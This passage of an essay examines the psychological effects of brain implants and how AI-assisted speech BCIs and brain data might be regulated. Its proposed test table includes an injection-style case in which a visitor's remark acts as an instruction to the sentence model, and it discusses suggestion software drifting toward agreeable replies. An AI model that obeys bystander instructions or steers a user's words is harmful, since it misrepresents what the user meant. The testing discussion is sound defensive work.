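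A change in the person is not always a harm. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, notes that experimental psychiatric treatments may aim to change a patient's emotions and behavior because the illness lies in them. It makes more sense to call a change harmful if the person would have wanted to avoid it, even if the change is not an illness. To apply that test, researchers need to know what to measure.

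Agency means being the source of one's own acts. Researchers can ask people how much control they felt and separately measure how much the software contributed, for example by counting how often it corrected the path of a robotic arm. The results may differ because a person can feel in control of a movement that software mostly steered. Authorship means that the words are one's own. Researchers can test this by later showing the user a sentence alongside some alternatives and asking which one they meant.

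Identity is harder to define. *Becoming more oneself?* discusses a 2008 proposal by Synofzik and Schlaepfer that treats sensory and motor states as part of personality. By that definition, any stimulator that relieves a tremor changes personality, which makes the term too broad to identify a harm. It is easier to test whether people keep the traits they value most, as judged by themselves and those who know them well.

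### Impulse control, mood and suicide

Most of the evidence comes from people with Parkinson's disease who have stimulators in the subthalamic nucleus, a structure that helps the brain delay an action while it weighs the options. *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) reviews three studies in which patients did a task with conflicting cues while stimulation was on and while it was off. In two, stimulation increased errors among the fastest responses but not among slower ones. The third found a similar effect that was not statistically significant.

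Herz and colleagues report that impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, become less common after surgery. Their explanation is that the disorders come largely from the dopamine drugs used to treat Parkinson's, and that stimulation lets doctors reduce the dose. Stimulation may therefore lead a patient to make hastier choices in a laboratory task while also making compulsive gambling less likely.

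An overall improvement can hide new cases. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German guideline, cites a study of 217 patients, 23 of whom had an impulse control disorder before surgery. A year later, 22 of the 23 had recovered, but eight patients had developed a new disorder. If all eight came from the 194 who had none before, about 4% of that group acquired one. *Predictors of short-term impulsive and compulsive behaviour after subthalamic stimulation* found that after six months, impulsive and compulsive behavior had improved in 29.1% of 55 patients and worsened in 27.3%. If a trial reported only the average change, readers could miss both groups.

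Mood can change in different directions over time. *Psychiatric Outcomes of Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pomes, D'Urso and colleagues, 2025), a review of 16 studies, found that some patients had brief euphoria or hypomania, a mild form of mania, soon after surgery, while apathy and depression were more of a concern later. In one group of patients, apathy rose from 3% before surgery to 25% after an average of six years. Stimulation may not explain all of that rise, because the disease also progressed and doctors had reduced the patients' medication. Other groups in the review had stable mood after five and eight years. None of the 16 studies was a randomized trial designed mainly to measure psychiatric effects.

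The evidence on suicide is mixed. An international survey of surgical centers counted 24 suicides among 5,311 Parkinson's patients with stimulators (0.45%), and twice as many attempts. The count doesn't show what would have happened without surgery. *Suicide in Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* compared the health records of 11,390 patients with stimulators and 11,390 without. Doctors had recorded suicidal thoughts in 2.4% of patients with stimulators and 3.7% of those without, and suicide attempts in 0.6% and 1.0%, respectively.

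These figures are reassuring, but they don't show that stimulation protects people. The researchers matched the groups for factors including age, antidepressant use and previous suicidality, but not for serious mental illness. Bipolar disorder was more than twice as common in the group without stimulators, and schizophrenia more than four times as common. The study also did not count deaths by suicide. The findings are a good reason not to refuse surgery solely for fear of suicide, but doctors still need to monitor patients afterwards.

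### Did stimulation change who people are?

Much of the concern about identity began with interviews. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six people who had received NeuroVista's seizure-warning implant. Four felt more confident or in control, one ignored the warnings, and one felt she had no control and became depressed. One of the four also came to see the device as part of herself ("it became me"). The implant only recorded brain activity, so an implant can affect how people see themselves without stimulating the brain.

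Gilbert and colleagues suggest that doctors may be justified in refusing such an implant to people who already struggle with how their illness affects their self-image. That conclusion seems too strong to base largely on one patient's distress. Interviews can reveal an effect that nobody thought to measure, but six interviews are too few to show how common it is or who is most at risk.

Gilbert later led a review arguing that claims about stimulation and personality went beyond the data. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) reports that the review found significant evidence of a link in only 12.5% of first-hand studies, and that the studies investigating the link had no control groups. The imbalance between claims and data seems to have lasted. Of the 77 papers covered by *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain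 Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were reviews or opinion pieces, ten were interview studies and only two presented original quantitative data.

Pugh and colleagues agree that such changes are probably rare and that ethicists should pay more attention to the evidence, but they doubt that better trials could always establish the cause. Researchers can compare the same patient with stimulation on and off. If the patient's personality changes only when stimulation is on, and the symptoms do not improve, stimulation is probably the direct cause. But the symptoms often improve at the same time, and then the personality change might come from feeling better. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a comparison group that had improved just as much without stimulation. Few such patients exist, because stimulation is usually a last resort.

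For Pugh and colleagues, an unwelcome change matters whatever its cause. This is right as far as the patient's interests go, but the cause still affects the remedy. A doctor may be able to redirect current that is reaching the wrong tissue, but new settings are unlikely to help a marriage that is under strain because one partner no longer needs care.

The best numbers come from *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), in which people with Parkinson's named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing before they had surgery. The patients and their care partners rated these characteristics at the time, and again six and twelve months after surgery. Of the 49 patients who completed the study, 23 had a meaningful increase in at least one characteristic after six months, and four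 had a meaningful decrease. The care partners' ratings were similar.

This is good evidence that most patients do not lose the traits they care about, but with only 49 patients, the true share who lose them could be from about 2% to 20%. The method can also miss a new trait, since a woman who feared losing her humor and kindness could keep both and still become reckless.

Standard personality tests can show less favorable results. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, patients and close relatives both reported that the patients became less conscientious and more prone to negative feelings. But 15 of the 32 participants had a drug pump instead of a stimulator, so brain stimulation cannot fully explain the changes.

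Researchers have also measured one part of agency, the feeling of being in control of one's life. In *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, 52 people with Parkinson's felt more in control of their lives after surgery but wanted less control over the stimulator. The most likely reason is that they came to trust the device. But apathy could also make someone less interested in the settings, so a trial should measure both.

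### What closed-loop trials measure

A closed-loop stimulator changes its output without a decision by the patient, yet most trials of these devices do not closely examine agency and identity. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop systems, mostly implants for epilepsy and movement disorders. None evaluated effects on identity. Fifteen measured quality of life after treatment, but only nine reported measuring it beforehand.

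Memory received more attention, with mixed results across 17 studies, 12 of which used neuropsychological tests. Quality of life improved in every study that measured it with a standard scale. Some of these scales include questions about memory, but a patient who has fewer seizures could get a better total score even if their memory has declined. Trials therefore need to report memory separately.

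Four of the papers reported suicidality. In a study of 256 people with a responsive stimulator for epilepsy, 9.8% had suicidal thoughts or behavior, and most of those people had a history of depression. A trial of 191 people found no significant difference in such events between real and sham stimulation. That comparison is better evidence about the stimulator's effect, though a trial of that size could miss a small increase in risk.

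The review has very little on closed-loop implants for depression or memory loss. Its only study of depression used brain scans and feedback instead of an implant, and none of the studies treated a memory disorder. The whole purpose of these implants is to change a person's mental life, so a symptom score is least adequate for judging them. Lampert and colleagues note that researchers often test a new stimulation therapy against a single clinical measure.

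*Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports interviews with six patients and five caregivers before surgery and nine months after stimulation began. Patients who benefited felt closer to the person they had been before the illness, but still far from who they wanted to be. Their relationships generally improved, though adjusting to new roles also caused difficulties. A depression score would have recorded the improvement in symptoms but missed these difficulties, which a trial could look for by including similar interviews.

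Closed-loop stimulation also complicates comparisons between "on" and "off", because the current may change many times a day. A better method is to log the current and ask the patient brief questions at random times, so that researchers could check whether mood or caution changes with the current. They would still have to account for the patient's symptoms, since the current rises and falls with them.

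### A sentence accepted to save effort

AI can also affect what people express even when it sends no current into the brain. Suppose a man with ALS has a speech BCI that suggests complete sentences. His daughter asks whether she should visit on Sunday. He is tired and wants to say, "Come if you like, but not for long." After his first few words, the software suggests "Come on Sunday, I'd love to see you." He accepts it because it is close enough and correcting it would take effort. The software then uses the sentence as training data.

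The implant's decoder may learn to turn a user's brain signals into the wrong words. The model that suggests sentences may also learn that the user tends to accept warm, agreeable replies, and offer more of them. Each time the user accepts one to save effort, the software becomes more likely to offer another.

*Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) uses the term "neuroadaptive overfitting" for this kind of failure, in which a system adapts to improve a short-term measure, such as speed or how readily the user accepts its output, and drifts from the user's lasting goals. The paper sets out a framework for studying the problem but does not measure how often it occurs or show that it has occurred in anyone with an implant.

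The definition requires that the AI's assistance change over repeated use, and that the short-term measure improve while an outcome chosen in advance gets worse. The cause must be how the system assists the user, not just decoding errors. If a fixed model always pushed the man towards agreeable replies, Nagarajan would call it over-assistance instead.

The problem could look like progress. As an invented example, suppose the man sends 100 messages a day and needs 4 seconds to accept a suggestion or 20 seconds to write his own.

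| | First month | After months of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions that match what he meant | 60 | 60 |
| Accepted suggestions that are close but not what he meant | 10 | 20 |
| Messages he writes himself | 30 | 20 |
| Total time per day | 880 seconds | 720 seconds |
| Messages that match what he meant | 90 | 80 |

The user accepts more suggestions and spends 18% less time writing, so a company that tracked only speed and acceptance would conclude that its product had improved. But twice as many of his messages now differ from what he meant. The usual accuracy test would not reveal this, because it gives him sentences to say instead of letting him choose what to say.

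Nagarajan proposes comparing different kinds of assistance on the same decoded brain signals. One version could show only the decoder's output, another could complete sentences freely, and a third could complete them only when the evidence was strong. A simpler check would work at home and take the man little more than a minute a day. For five randomly chosen messages a day, the software could hold back its suggestion until he had finished writing, then ask him whether the suggestion would have meant the same as what he wrote.

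People often accept ready-made phrases, on their phones and in greeting cards. Someone who knowingly gives up some precision for speed is exercising agency, and Nagarajan accepts that some users will want to. A user may be happy with a stock reply about lunch but not about whether to go on a ventilator. Nagarajan suggests fast assistance when the intention is clear and little is at stake, and a request for confirmation when a mistake would matter. But the software has to recognize which messages matter, and too many requests for confirmation would make it tiring to use.

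Users may also fail to notice that the software is responsible. *Consent in flux* cites interviews with nine BCI users, who tended to blame themselves when the system made an error. One was cross with herself for not concentrating. A user who thinks this way is unlikely to report a misleading suggestion to the manufacturer.

Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that when a decoder decodes meaning instead of sounds or movements, the language model can outweigh the evidence from the brain. The software could save both the decoder's original output and the final sentence, so that an investigator could see what the language model had added.

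### What trials, labels and injury reports record

Ethics boards are supposed to consider these effects before a trial begins. Wilkins and colleagues list personality changes and a weaker sense of agency or authenticity among the risks of implanted BCIs, but say that boards find personality changes harder to define than surgical risks. A consent form can therefore warn of an effect that the trial has no way to detect.

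The American reporting rules are no better suited to the problem. If the man's decoder meets the accuracy stated on its label, his unintended messages would probably not count as a malfunction, and they would not normally count as a serious injury. The maker could treat them as a complaint if the man raised them, but he would have to notice them first.

Severe psychiatric effects such as mania or attempted suicide are easier to report because they have medical names, while no comparable diagnosis exists for a patient who agrees more readily than before. Even effects with established diagnosis codes can go unrecorded. *Suicide in Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* relied on codes that doctors enter for billing, and it acknowledges that doctors may leave some out.

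### Who can report a change in judgment

A patient whose judgment has changed may struggle to notice the change. Someone made euphoric by stimulation might sincerely say that they have never felt better and do not want the settings changed. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, researchers worried about patients who do not recognize that their mental state is causing problems.

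Pugh and colleagues point out that this is less of a problem with most drugs, because they wear off between doses and patients regularly find out what they are like with less of the drug. Deep brain stimulation is often continuous, so patients usually decide whether to continue it while it is affecting them.

Relatives may notice personality changes that the patient does not. *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation* found that patients, caregivers and clinicians gave similar ratings of the patient's personality before surgery. After surgery, families reported more apathy and less restraint, but the patients' own ratings did not change significantly. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* also found that reports from people close to the patient are useful, particularly when the patient may be unaware of a change.

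But relatives can miss changes too. In *Caregiver burden and caregiver appraisal of psychiatric symptoms*, a psychiatrist and a neurologist identified patients who had developed new psychiatric symptoms because of stimulation. These patients' caregivers gave ratings of impulsiveness that did not differ significantly from those given by other patients' caregivers. Relatives also have their own interests. A husband used to making every decision may describe his wife's new confidence as a personality change for the worse.

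A diary can help if it records events as well as feelings. Someone whose standards have shifted may rate a reckless week as good, but the diary will still show their spending and lack of sleep. Doctors can compare these entries with the stimulation settings at the time.

Turning stimulation off for a while gives the patient another point of view, but symptoms may return, and apathy that has developed over years will not reverse quickly. With severe depression, even a short break could be dangerous. The patient's opinion during the break is not necessarily truer, since depression may make them feel that no treatment is worthwhile.

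Merner and colleagues' method suggests adding a step before surgery, in which patients write down which traits they most want to keep, which changes would worry them, and who may raise concerns with the doctor. This would give everyone a standard that stimulation has not influenced. It should prompt a conversation rather than settle the matter, because people can change their minds for good reasons. A man who feared becoming less cautious may find that he enjoys taking more risks and can handle the consequences.

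## Proposals to extend or replace the implant rules

Most reform proposals would keep premarket approval and add duties after approval, when a decoder changes most. Others would take AI out of device law, or test it roughly as medical boards test doctors. Laws on brain data instead govern what companies may do with the recordings.

### Approvals that expire and compulsory registries

A US premarket approval normally has no end date. The FDA could instead approve an implant for five years and renew the approval only if the maker showed that the current version, with all its updates, still performed as well as the version tested in the trial. European drug law is stricter, requiring conditional authorizations to be renewed every year. For implants, the proposal closest to this is Rome and colleagues' periodic panel review.

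An expiry date on approval would make the company bear the consequences of delay. A company that is late with a required study can usually keep selling its device while the FDA decides what to do. Under the proposal, it would lose the right to sell when the approval expired.

The best objection to approvals that expire is that patients still have the implant in their heads after the approval lapses. If the maker of a speech BCI could no longer sell it, the company would lose the income that pays for recalibration and spare parts, and existing users might lose the ability to speak through the device. A lapse should therefore stop new implantations but let the company keep supporting existing users. Even then, a company with only one product might not survive. The EU is moving in the opposite direction and has proposed ending fixed five-year recertification.

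A compulsory registry would help compensate for the small number of people who have each company's implant. Suppose five companies have each implanted 60 people, and nobody has had a stroke. Each company's data alone can rule out only a stroke risk above about 5%, but the combined data can rule out a risk above about 1%. The pooled figure is useful only for hazards that the implants share, so it would reveal little about a device in a vein if the other four were in the cortex. A registry could also include the questions about mood and personality that most trials leave out.

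Privacy is harder to protect in a brain-implant registry than in a pacemaker registry. If only 60 people in a country have a certain implant, a diagnosis and a date of surgery may be enough to identify one of them. The registry should therefore hold outcomes and software versions, while the maker keeps the brain recordings.

### Monitoring in daily use

The FDA has been asking how to monitor AI devices after sale but has not settled whether it needs new powers to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service, the GAO recommended in 2024 that the agency "identify and document the specific changes to its statutory authorities" it would need to oversee AI devices, and then report them to Congress.

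On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use and to detect and correct changes over time (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Its questions covered which measures to use and how to balance human and automated review (Katten, *FDA Seeks Stakeholder Feedback on AI-Enabled Medical Device Performance*). The agency said it was asking because existing tests establish a baseline but cannot predict how a device will behave in changing conditions (Medical Device Network, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*). The American Hospital Association wanted the FDA to update its injury reporting system for faults specific to AI, such as drift.

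Congress also ordered the FDA to report within 90 days on whether it needed new powers to monitor AI devices in use. The House took up the spending act on November 12, 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025), so the report was due around February 10, 2026. There is no public sign that the FDA delivered it. The Congressional Research Service described the order in June without mentioning a result, and the website Legis1 still referred to the report "whenever delivered".

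The FDA may have sent the report privately. It may also have felt little pressure, because Congress often puts such orders in the documents that accompany a spending bill. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* that such orders lack the force of law, though Congress generally expects agencies to comply.

Monitoring a BCI is in one way easier than monitoring software that reads scans, because the implant already records all the necessary data. But measuring accuracy still requires prompted sentences or the user's corrections. Continuous monitoring could also mean that a company keeps a copy of everything the user says. Software on the user's computer could avoid most of this privacy problem by calculating the error rate there and sending only the result.

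A log of updates that the regulator could inspect at any time would be an easier step, since the maker already has to document its changes. The log could include the date of each update, its test results and the number of users who went back to an earlier version.

The objection is that the log would grow too quickly to review. If 500 users each produced 100 sentences a day and their decoders retrained after every one, the log would gain 50,000 versions daily. An agency short of staff needs a summary and an alarm, triggered, for example, when more than 2% of users go back to an earlier version in a week. The rule should also state that the FDA's access to the log does not mean it has approved the updates. Otherwise, a maker sued over a faulty update could argue that the FDA had seen and accepted it.

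The Senate's health committee has suggested using evidence from daily use to move AI devices between risk classes. Its report does not bind the FDA, despite the word "Mandates" in the title of Innolitics' *US Senate Mandates New Tailwinds for AI/ML Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The change would make little difference to a permanent BCI, because years of good decoding do not make brain surgery less risky. Sentence-completion software sold separately from the implant is a better candidate for reclassification.

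### Kim's case against device law

Kim (2026) argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that machine learning does not belong in device law. The FDA proposed treating some medical software as devices in a 1987 draft policy, and later included AI because it works through software. Kim considers both steps mistakes. An engineer can review an ordinary program piece by piece because someone wrote each part for a purpose. But training fills a neural network with numbers that nobody chose individually, and two networks with the same design can behave differently.

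This is a serious problem for 510(k) clearance, because a maker can rely on technical similarity to an earlier product. Kim reports that 1,195 of 1,247 authorized AI devices (96%) took that route. The chain of predicates for one of them, a program that assesses breast density, goes back to products without AI. Kim also cites a review of 86 AI systems for reading medical images, 70 of which did worse on data from outside their development. Performance fell by five percentage points or less for about half of the 86, but by more than 20 for a few.

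Most of Kim's argument does not apply to brain implants. Only 16 of the devices Kim counted were in Class III. A permanent speech BCI needs PMA, which does not depend on similarity to another product. Kim also makes 510(k) review sound less demanding than it is in practice. Precision, for example, submitted bench tests and a pig study for its electrode array.

Kim's argument is stronger when applied to changes made after approval. A 180-day supplement without new clinical data is in effect a claim of equivalence in which the predicate is the maker's own earlier product. Heart implants have built up long chains of supplements, much like the chains Kim criticizes. The claim of equivalence is weakest for a new neural network, for the reason Kim gives.

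Kim has doubts about change control plans too. In one experiment that Kim cites, researchers retrained the same language model repeatedly, varying only the random starting values in its last layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. So a plan that lists only "retraining" gives little indication of how well the updated decoder will work for patients. But a plan with a good acceptance test requires the maker to measure each new decoder before using it, which is the kind of evidence Kim wants. A weekly refit that starts from the current weights is also a smaller change than replacing a layer with random numbers.

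Kim's premise that all current medical AI models are locked, and that none is capable of true continuous learning, does not fit BCIs well. Participant T15's speech decoder retrained itself at home on sentences he had confirmed. Researchers can debate whether that is "true" continuous learning, but the decoder changed in use, and a regulator has to deal with the change.

Kim offers three remedies. The most modest would let an AI device claim a predicate only if it performs at least as well as the predicate on recent data from outside its training set. This would not help with an implant that has PMA, but it would be more useful for sentence-completion accessories, some of which could reach the market through 510(k).

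The second proposal is to regulate medical AI as a drug. Kim's analogy is good because researchers can't predict all of a drug's effects, or a model's, from its structure and have to test it in people. But different parts of the FDA would then review an implant's electrodes and its decoder, although accuracy depends on both. Kim also suggests that each new version of a model should arguably require a new application for human testing. Under that rule, a BCI could not recalibrate every week.

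Kim prefers a new FDA center for medical AI, which could keep test data and develop standards, but concedes that the agency is unlikely to prioritize this after the staff cuts of 2025. For implants, a new center might have greater drawbacks than Kim allows, because few reviewers understand both electrodes and machine learning, and it could split that expertise between two offices. Adding AI specialists to the office that already reviews neurological devices would be more sensible.

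### Testing a language model like a doctor

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It describes a "competency-based" approach, loosely modeled on how doctors qualify, in which a device would pass standard tests and then show that it works in conditions close to real care. The agency's reason is that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large" for the usual testing on a representative sample, as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

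FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is an early request for ideas. It states that it is not draft guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The FDA would set the amount of testing according to how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Covington points out that the paper does not connect these factors to Classes I to III. A speech BCI is also hard to rate on them. The examples in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) concern software that informs or directs patients, whereas a sentence-completion model supplies words that other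 people take to be the user's own. The same model could also make a harmless error in a sentence about tea and a possibly fatal one in a sentence about a ventilator.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten abilities that the FDA might test. The agency has not applied them to a speech BCI, but a test for one might look like this:

| Ability | What the tester does | What counts as failure |
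|---|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | Has the user try to say "I can't breathe" when the signal is weak | The model offers small talk or a milder complaint |
| Keeping to its task | Has a visitor say something that sounds like an instruction to the model | The model obeys, or answers on the user's behalf |
| Showing uncertainty | Runs recordings made while the user was resting | The model produces a fluent sentence |
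| Accuracy at the task | Hides the suggestion until the user has finished writing | The suggestion means something different |
| Handling numbers | Includes doses, times and sums of money | The model changes a number |
| Communication | Asks the user to refuse, complain and disagree | The suggestions are mostly agreeable |
| Consistency | Runs the same recording 20 times | The meaning changes between runs |
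| Fairness between groups | Includes dialects, second languages and unusual names | Accuracy is much lower for some users |
| Taking actions | Lets the model draft a message or a purchase | The model sends or buys without confirmation |

The tenth ability, gathering information, would mean asking the user a short question when two interpretations are equally likely, but not so often that the user gives up.

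After these tests, the FDA might want confirmation in more realistic conditions. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the model runs during normal use but nobody sees its output. This suits a speech BCI well because the maker could compare the hidden suggestions with what people went on to write. Another option is to have actors play an impatient nurse or a relative who keeps interrupting.

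For questions with no single right answer, the FDA is considering a panel of clinicians, or the performance of a typical clinician, as the standard. That makes sense for medical advice, but no clinician is an expert on what an implant user meant to say, so the user has to be the judge.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) objects more generally that the approach largely renames the verification and validation that device makers already do, without explaining how to set the requirements for a generative model. The required sample size is also unsettled. If a model handled 200 urgent messages without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, someone who sent two such messages a week could expect more than one serious mistake a year.

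The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favors this, arguing that a trial measures only one version of a product at one moment. The argument is reasonable, but Innolitics sells services to companies that would save money on trials. Lenz notes that the FDA has allowed for this trade-off in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

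The parts of a speech BCI should need different amounts of evidence before approval. Later monitoring cannot undo brain surgery, so the electrodes and the basic decoder need full evidence first. A user can switch off sentence completion and go back to plain decoding, so it is reasonable to accept more uncertainty about that feature, as long as plain decoding works well enough on its own.

The FDA suggests that when a device maker licenses a language model from another company, the model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file on the model's training data, its known failures and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Innolitics reports that the FDA recognizes developers have little incentive to disclose this information, so a BCI maker would still need a contract that keeps the model version from changing.

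The FDA has already tried assessing companies instead of products. In a pilot program that Kim describes, it chose nine companies with good records and gave their software a faster review. Some senators objected that this exceeded the agency's powers, and the FDA acknowledged when the pilot ended that it would need new legislation. A company's good record is also weak evidence about a particular decoder.

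### Laws on brain data

None of these proposals would stop a company from selling its users' brain recordings. Device reviewers examine whether an implant is safe, effective and secure against attack. An implant could meet all three requirements while its maker used the recordings to work out when each user was tired and most likely to agree to a paid upgrade.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that makes brain-sensing headsets, to delete the data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. The case shows that courts can enforce the protection against makers of consumer products with no medical purpose. But a constitutional principle does not specify which recordings an implant maker may keep, or for how long.

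Several US states have added brain data to their privacy laws. Colorado and California did so in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Companies in Colorado generally need consent before they use this data, while California mainly lets people limit its use and opt out of its sale. Unlike device law, these rights cover resale directly.

These state laws also have gaps. Colorado's definition covers only data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone, and a BCI maker could argue that using data to tune a sales pitch doesn't identify anyone. California's definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. Decoded text probably counts as neural data there, but a record of which suggestions the user accepted may not, although it could reveal just as much about how to persuade them. Both states also exempt much of the health information that federal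 medical privacy rules cover.

The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators proposed in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to study brain data and recommend rules. It would not create such rights itself. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. The recommendation is the broadest of these measures. It covers mental privacy and freedom of thought as well as data, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees. It is not binding, so its effect depends on what governments do with it.

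The best objection to privacy laws based on consent is that a person who needs an implant to speak cannot easily refuse the terms. A better rule for implants would ban a few uses, such as selling recordings or using them for advertising, even with the user's consent. Strict privacy rules can also conflict with safety, because investigators may need recordings that the company has deleted. The law could let the company keep short, encrypted samples for use only in investigations.

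### Matching proposals to problems

These proposals give the least attention to the loss of support for implants, though it is a recurring problem. *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology* (Shah, Pathuri and colleagues, 2026) lists three retinal implant projects, besides the Argus II, that ended for lack of money between 2018 and 2024, although one also had poor durability. A trust or insurance policy, paid for before the first operation, would address this problem more directly than any change to the approval process.

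| Proposal | Accumulated change | Small samples | Psychological effects | Lost support | Data use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval that expires | Yes | Partly, if renewal requires new data | Only if renewal requires measuring them | No, and it could make this worse | No |
| Compulsory registry | Partly, if it records software versions | Yes, for shared hazards | Yes, if it asks about them | No | No, and it adds a privacy risk |
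| Update log open to the regulator | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Monitoring in daily use | Yes | Partly | Only if it goes beyond accuracy | No | No, and it needs privacy limits |
| New FDA center for AI | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Competency test | Partly, if the maker repeats it | No | Partly, for influence on what users say | No | No |
| Brain data laws | No | No | Partly, for persuasion | No | Yes |
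| Support fund or insurance | No | No | No | Yes | No |
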